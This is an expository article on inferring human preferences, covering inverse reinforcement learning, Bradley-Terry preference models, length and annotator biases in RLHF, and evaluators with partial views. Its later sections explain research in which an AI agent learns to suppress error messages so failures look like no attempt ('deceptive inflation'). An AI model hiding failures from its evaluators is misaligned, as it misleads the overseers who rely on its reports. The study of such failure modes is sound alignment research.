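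A planner learned from a person's gambles may not describe how that person walks home. Anderson and colleagues note that research on other sports, where the reward is also winning, has found mixed results. Soccer players taking penalties choose much as the theory predicts, while American football teams on first down and baseball pitchers don't. These are different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. In Kim and colleagues' two traffic tasks, impulsive people's planning depth shifted in opposite directions, which also counts against assuming one planner for everything. A direct test would fit a person's planner in one paid task, then use it to infer the rewards the experimenter had set in another.

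### What people look at while planning

Some experiments record part of the planning as well as the choice. The researcher hides the payoffs on a map, and the participant uncovers them one at a time by clicking, often for a fee, before choosing a route. The clicks show which places the participant considered and when they stopped looking.

Suppose the café pays 4, and home pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A participant who doesn't click should go home, for an average of 5. One who clicks on home can go there if it pays 10 and to the café otherwise, for an average of 7, so the click is worth 2. If the participant clicks only when the fee is below 1, they seem to treat the effort of looking and thinking as equivalent to an extra fee of 1. *Measuring the Cost of Planning with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Felso, Jain and Lieder, describes a project to infer how each person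 experiences the costs and benefits of deliberate decision-making. The project is based on the assumption that people make many poor decisions because they weigh those costs and benefits short-sightedly.

The participant might also find clicking effortless but misjudge the odds. If they think there is a 75% chance that home pays 10, they expect 7.5 without clicking and 8.5 with it, so they too will pay only 1 for a click. The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by stating the odds and checking that the participant understands them. Even then, a participant who never clicks on distant places may be unable to plan that far ahead, or may not want to go there.

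The effort of thinking offers another explanation of Boltzmann choice. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which learning about the options takes effort and a person gathers the amount of information that best justifies it. Their choices can then follow the Boltzmann formula. The result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence means tracking what the person has learned so far. At the fork, the occasional trip to the café could then come from a sensible decision to stop thinking, as well as from a mistake or from hunger. Clicks would help distinguish hunger from a decision to stop thinking, because a hungry walker could choose the café even after looking at everything.

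### Alice's two programs

An observer who could read the planner's program would have even more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold, only the other two tens beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, rather than folding and giving up the money she has already bet.

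Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win big so that he likes her. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but she could rationally call under either one, depending on what she believes. She might call for the money because the cards make her likely to win, or call to please Bob because his confidence makes her expect to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version:

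- The program for money estimates the chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half.
- The program for love estimates the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half.

Both Alices make the same call, but anyone who reads their programs can tell which one is playing. In practice, we could also watch Alice play other hands, such as one where she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that when we judge people this way, we already make many normative assumptions.

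The programs are easy to interpret because their variables have helpful names. If the variable called "chance of winning" in the program for money actually stored Bob's chance of winning, and Alice called when it was above one half, she would be trying to lose. To interpret the program, the observer has to connect its symbols to things in the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. To interpret a person, the observer would also have to work out what in the brain corresponds to the symbols.

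An observer could test what the variable represents by changing the cards and checking whether it rises when Alice's hand improves. If it does, the variable is probably an estimate of her chance of winning. But the program for money contains only a rule for calling and no separate reward. The rule fits both someone who wants money and chooses well and someone who wants to lose money and always chooses badly. Internal evidence can show which facts Alice uses and how she combines them, but calling one of her choices a mistake still requires a judgement about what she wants.

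### Judgements about mistakes

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their impossibility result applies to human observers too, so people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour. They suggest using this agreement to find normative assumptions for a machine.

A few judgements about which actions were mistakes can reveal a lot about a person's planner. Suppose people agree that the two-step walker made a mistake by going to the café on the old map, but not by going home after the shortcut opened. The table shows how much the walker loses at the fork in each case under six explanations that all fit the behaviour.

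| Explanation | Loss from going to the café on the old map | Loss from going home after the shortcut opens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers home, plans two steps ahead | 3.69 | 0 |
| Mirror image of that pair | 0 | 5.4 |
| Wants nothing (indifferent pair) | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to make exactly these turns (greedy pair) | 0 | 0 |
| Hates every turn they choose (anti-greedy pair) | 1 | 1 |
| Plans exactly, gets no pleasure from arriving after more than two steps | 0 | 0 |

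Only the first explanation implies a loss where people see a mistake and no loss where they don't. The two judgements therefore single it out, which no amount of behaviour could do. They don't determine how much better home is, because any value of home above about 4.94 would also make the café trip a mistake.

The method is only as good as the judgements it relies on, and Armstrong and Mindermann's examples showed that these vary between cultures and between people. They also cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983), who found that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), who found that people are partly blind to their own biases. We therefore can't simply rely on a person's own account of their values and biases.

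This variation is a problem in cases like the gambler who switches to the £110, a choice closely related to the Allais paradox. One judge may call the switch an error in handling probabilities, while another may think the gambler has good reason to value certainty. A machine choosing for the gambler would pick different options depending on which judge it followed.

But disagreement doesn't make every judgement unreliable. Nearly everyone named the right goal in Rane and colleagues' easier mazes, whereas Evans and colleagues' judges were almost evenly split over the diner with three lunches. An observer could rely on the judgements that nearly everyone shares and stay uncertain about the rest.

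One could also assume that people make the best use of limited thinking. Many apparent biases might then be good shortcuts, at least in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. At the fork, stopping after two steps is a good shortcut only if the effort of thinking one step further leaves the walker worse off by more than 3.69. Even then, home is the better place to end up, so a machine that can easily do the extra thinking should take the walker there.

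In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed building a reward function from the comparisons that people make in their heads between imagined situations. People's preferences about their own preferences would help resolve conflicts between these comparisons. The plan needs normative assumptions as well as internal evidence, because someone still has to decide which mental events count as comparisons and how to weigh them. Rohin Shah's doubts about trying to infer all of a person's values also apply to this plan.

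The more of a person's behaviour a machine classifies as mistaken, the more reasons it has to intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, and they admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. Judges who only mark wrong turns would miss that the walker may want to choose their own way home, even if they sometimes choose badly.

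## Does preference feedback avoid the problem?

A machine could show the walker two walks and record which one they prefer, instead of inferring what they want from the walks they take. Developers train many AI systems this way, including the language models behind chatbots, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators see two outputs and pick the better one, an algorithm fits a reward function to thousands of these choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well.

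The fitting step needs a formula for how an evaluator chooses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(B)-r(A)\right)}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $\exp(r(A))$ gives $\exp(r(A))/(\exp(r(A))+\exp(r(B)))$, which is the probability that a Boltzmann planner with a noise level of 1 chooses A over B. So the algorithm still assumes a map from reward to behaviour, one in which all of the evaluator's errors are random. If the walker compares a completed trip home, worth 7.29, with a completed trip to the café, worth 3.6, the formula gives a 97.6% chance that they pick home, the same as at the fork.

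### One form for several kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices of this sort. Their framework needs a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. The person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\right)}$$

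where $\beta$ is one divided by the noise level.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that the option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

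Someone who pushes a robot off a rug shows that they prefer the resulting path to the paths other pushes would have produced.

The experimenter knows the options in a comparison because they chose them, but someone observing a demonstration has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function. For example, if a walker goes to a café when the road home is closed, an observer who thinks home was an option will conclude that the walker prefers the café.

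### What comparisons make easier

Comparisons also require less planning. When comparing two completed trips, the two-step walker can see where both end, so their short horizon no longer matters. This works only if the trips are complete. If the experimenter shows just the first two steps of each, one ends at the café and the other at a street corner, and the walker has to look ahead again.

With enough comparisons, the ambiguity that remains under a known planner also becomes harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates an earlier result about evaluators who see everything that happens and follow the formula at a known noise level. Their choice probabilities for all pairs of trips determine each trip's total reward, up to a constant shared by all trips. Potential shaping can still change the rewards of individual steps, but under the usual conditions it doesn't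 change the ranking of whole trips.

### One point for length

Now suppose the evaluator makes a systematic error by always adding 1 point to a long answer. They compare a short answer of quality 2 with a long answer of quality 1.5. Without the extra point, they would pick the long answer 38% of the time. With it, they judge the long answer to be worth 2.5 and pick it 62% of the time.

An algorithm that assumes the Bradley-Terry model fits the difference in reward that would produce 62%. This difference is $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5 in favour of the long answer, when the short one is really better by 0.5. This one-point error becomes part of the fitted reward function, and a system trained on that function would learn to write long answers. As in the fork example, neither more data nor a fitted noise level would correct the error.

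The repair is to put the point into the choice model, as a bonus $b$ for long answers:

$$P(\text{long preferred to short}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(\text{short})-r(\text{long})-b\right)}$$

With $b = 1$, the algorithm correctly infers that the short answer is better by 0.5. But if $b$ is unknown, the votes determine only the sum $r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}) + b = 0.5$. The votes fit perfectly if the bonus is 0 and the long answer is better by 0.5, but also if the bonus is 0.5 and the answers are equally good. Comparing two long answers doesn't help, because the bonus cancels. The observer can rank answers within each group, but can't compare long answers with short ones.

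### Is the point a want or an error?

The evaluator may really want longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of it. Thorough explanations tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for more detail, so removing the effect everywhere can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

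Because the experimenter chooses the options, the experiment can at least separate length from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for language models used as judges, by comparing an answer with padded and shortened versions of it. A judge that chooses only by length and one that chooses only by quality should both prefer the original to the shortened version, but only the first should prefer the padded version to the original. Three of the five judges favoured padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference, and one slightly disfavoured them.

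In the example above, the experimenter could pad the short answer with filler. The evaluator would then prefer the padded version 73% of the time. If we assume that filler adds nothing of value, the two versions have the same reward and the bonus must be 1. We couldn't determine the bonus from the votes without this normative assumption, which is about as safe as such assumptions get. The estimate must also hold for answers that are long for better reasons.

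*One Bias After Another* (2026) makes a similar assumption for school mathematics, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. Its stated aim is to prevent length from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer, not to remove every effect of length. It also finds that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise long answers.

### Learning the evaluators along with the reward

Several evaluators provide more information than one. Suppose the first evaluator picks the long answer 62% of the time and a second picks it 38% of the time. If they share one underlying reward function, their length bonuses must differ by 1. But the first might overrate length by 1, the second might underrate it by 1, or each might be wrong by 0.5.

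Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this in general. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. They add a bias $\theta_k$ for each annotator $k$ towards a chosen attribute, such as length. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For any number $c$, the changes

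$$r(y) \to r(y) + c\,\delta(y), \qquad \theta_k \to \theta_k - c \ \text{ for every } k$$

leave all vote probabilities the same. If shared comparisons connect all the annotators, the votes determine every difference between their biases but never the average. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of $c$ normative. By default, their method keeps the attribute as common as it was before preference training, or the user can set a target.

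The researchers first tested this with planted biases. Each answer ended with a signature, and sixty simulated annotators favoured certain names by about one point on average. Before preference training, the smaller of two language models signed with a woman's name 49.8% of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96.4%, while the pooled version of their method, which learns one shared bias, raised it to only 54.9%. Across two kinds of name and both models, the method removed 81–95% of the shift. The test was favourable because the researchers knew that the preference for certain names was an error and that the original model was nearly balanced, so the default was close to the right answer.

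When each annotator had a separate learned bias, the estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for one attribute and 0.98 for the other. But adding the same amount to every estimate wouldn't change the correlation, so this checks only the differences between annotators.

With votes from 227 real annotators, DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word), and the new method removed about half of the increase. A method built specifically for length removed 77–89% of the increase on the two models. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this was too much, because the fitted rewards then predicted votes less well when the answers differed in length than when they didn't. But equal accuracy in both cases may not be ideal if the annotators partly want longer answers. They suggest estimating the average bias from a few annotators known to be unbiased,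 but someone would have to decide who those annotators are.

Annotators can also differ in how reliably they choose the better answer. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a number that depends on the person:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-s(x)\,[\,r(A)-r(B)\,]\right)}$$

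Here $x$ describes the annotator, and $s(x)$ is high for someone who rarely errs and negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Reversing the signs of both $s$ and $r$ gives the same votes, so the mirror-image solution from inverse reinforcement learning also exists here. Liu and colleagues rule it out by fixing part of $s$ in advance. For instance, if $s$ is 1 plus an unknown multiple of a person's years of training, then an untrained person has $s = 1$ and is assumed to choose the better answer more often than not. This works as long as the learned part of $s$ can't cancel the fixed part.

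Noise may also depend on the answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a standard deviation, and proves that comparisons can't determine both. Doubling every average and standard deviation changes no vote. The paper therefore adds two judgements about each answer on its own, such as whether it is worth more than 0 and whether it is worth more than 2. If 84% of evaluators say yes to the first question and 16% to the second, the average and standard deviation are both 1. These judgements determine the scale but don't remove the point added for length, because an evaluator who adds it in comparisons may also add it here.

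*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also treats bias as a property of the particular responses, so it adjusts the assumed noise for those responses instead of fitting one level for everyone. Assuming more noise in suspect votes can give them less influence than the rest. But if the evaluator favours the longer answer in every comparison between a long and a short one, the remaining votes cannot correct the error.

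### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also judge well but not know what they are judging. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 to the evaluator, and may then try to install a second package, worth another 10. The attempt succeeds half the time, and a failure subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt looks like no attempt. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1.

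An open attempt ends at 11 or −4 and is worth 3.5 on average. A hidden attempt ends at 11 or −5 and is worth 3. Suppose an evaluator who sees only the driver in the log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely. They value that log at −2, the average of −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for no attempt. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator's choices reflect the true values will teach the agent to hide its errors, unless the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

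Lang and colleagues prove that errors of this kind take one of two forms. They assume that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the policy that looks best isn't the best one, and the best one doesn't look best, then the learned policy does at least one of two things compared with the best policy:

- It makes the evaluator overestimate it more and so looks better, which they call deceptive inflation.
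- It gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. An agent might write long logs that the evaluator doesn't want to read, just to prove that an installation worked.

The algorithm could instead model what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices weren't enough to determine the rewards.

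Their theorem describes what remains unknown even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator. The algorithm can't detect a constant added to every reward, or any change in the rewards that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes no comparison. An agent trained on the altered rewards could then have a strong reason to suppress errors.

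When no such ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result for the discount, although the bound on the errors in the inferred values can be loose if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish some outcomes.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that evaluators think in terms of features rather than forming probabilities over every possible history of a computer, which nobody does. An evaluator's grade is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. Lang and Forré mostly use numerical grades instead of comparisons to keep the mathematics simple.

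In one example, an evaluator grades code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices vulnerabilities, the grades contain no information about how much they mind them, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the grades as well as the true one.

Adding a block in which they do notice the vulnerability solves this. Suppose they give 2 to the block where they missed it and −3 to an otherwise identical block where they noticed it. An observer who knows what they noticed can conclude that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, but one who assumes they noticed everything has two blocks with the same features and different grades. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the grades determine the value of all possible behaviour if each behaviour's features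 are a weighted sum of those the evaluator perceived in the graded examples.

The observer still has to know what the evaluator noticed, because a good grade for vulnerable code could mean either that the evaluator missed the flaw or that they saw it and don't mind it.

Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of values and grades that the exact one can, and if the grades leave no ambiguity within it. But a broader model always has at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, which is the same trade-off as with a longer list of biases. They propose building the broader model from a large AI model's internal representations, perhaps with a prompt to consider the input as a typical human evaluator would. They haven't tested this, and they consider matching the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative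 part. The AI model would have to miss what the evaluator misses, and even when a model can imitate a person's answers, it's unclear whether its internal representations change to match.
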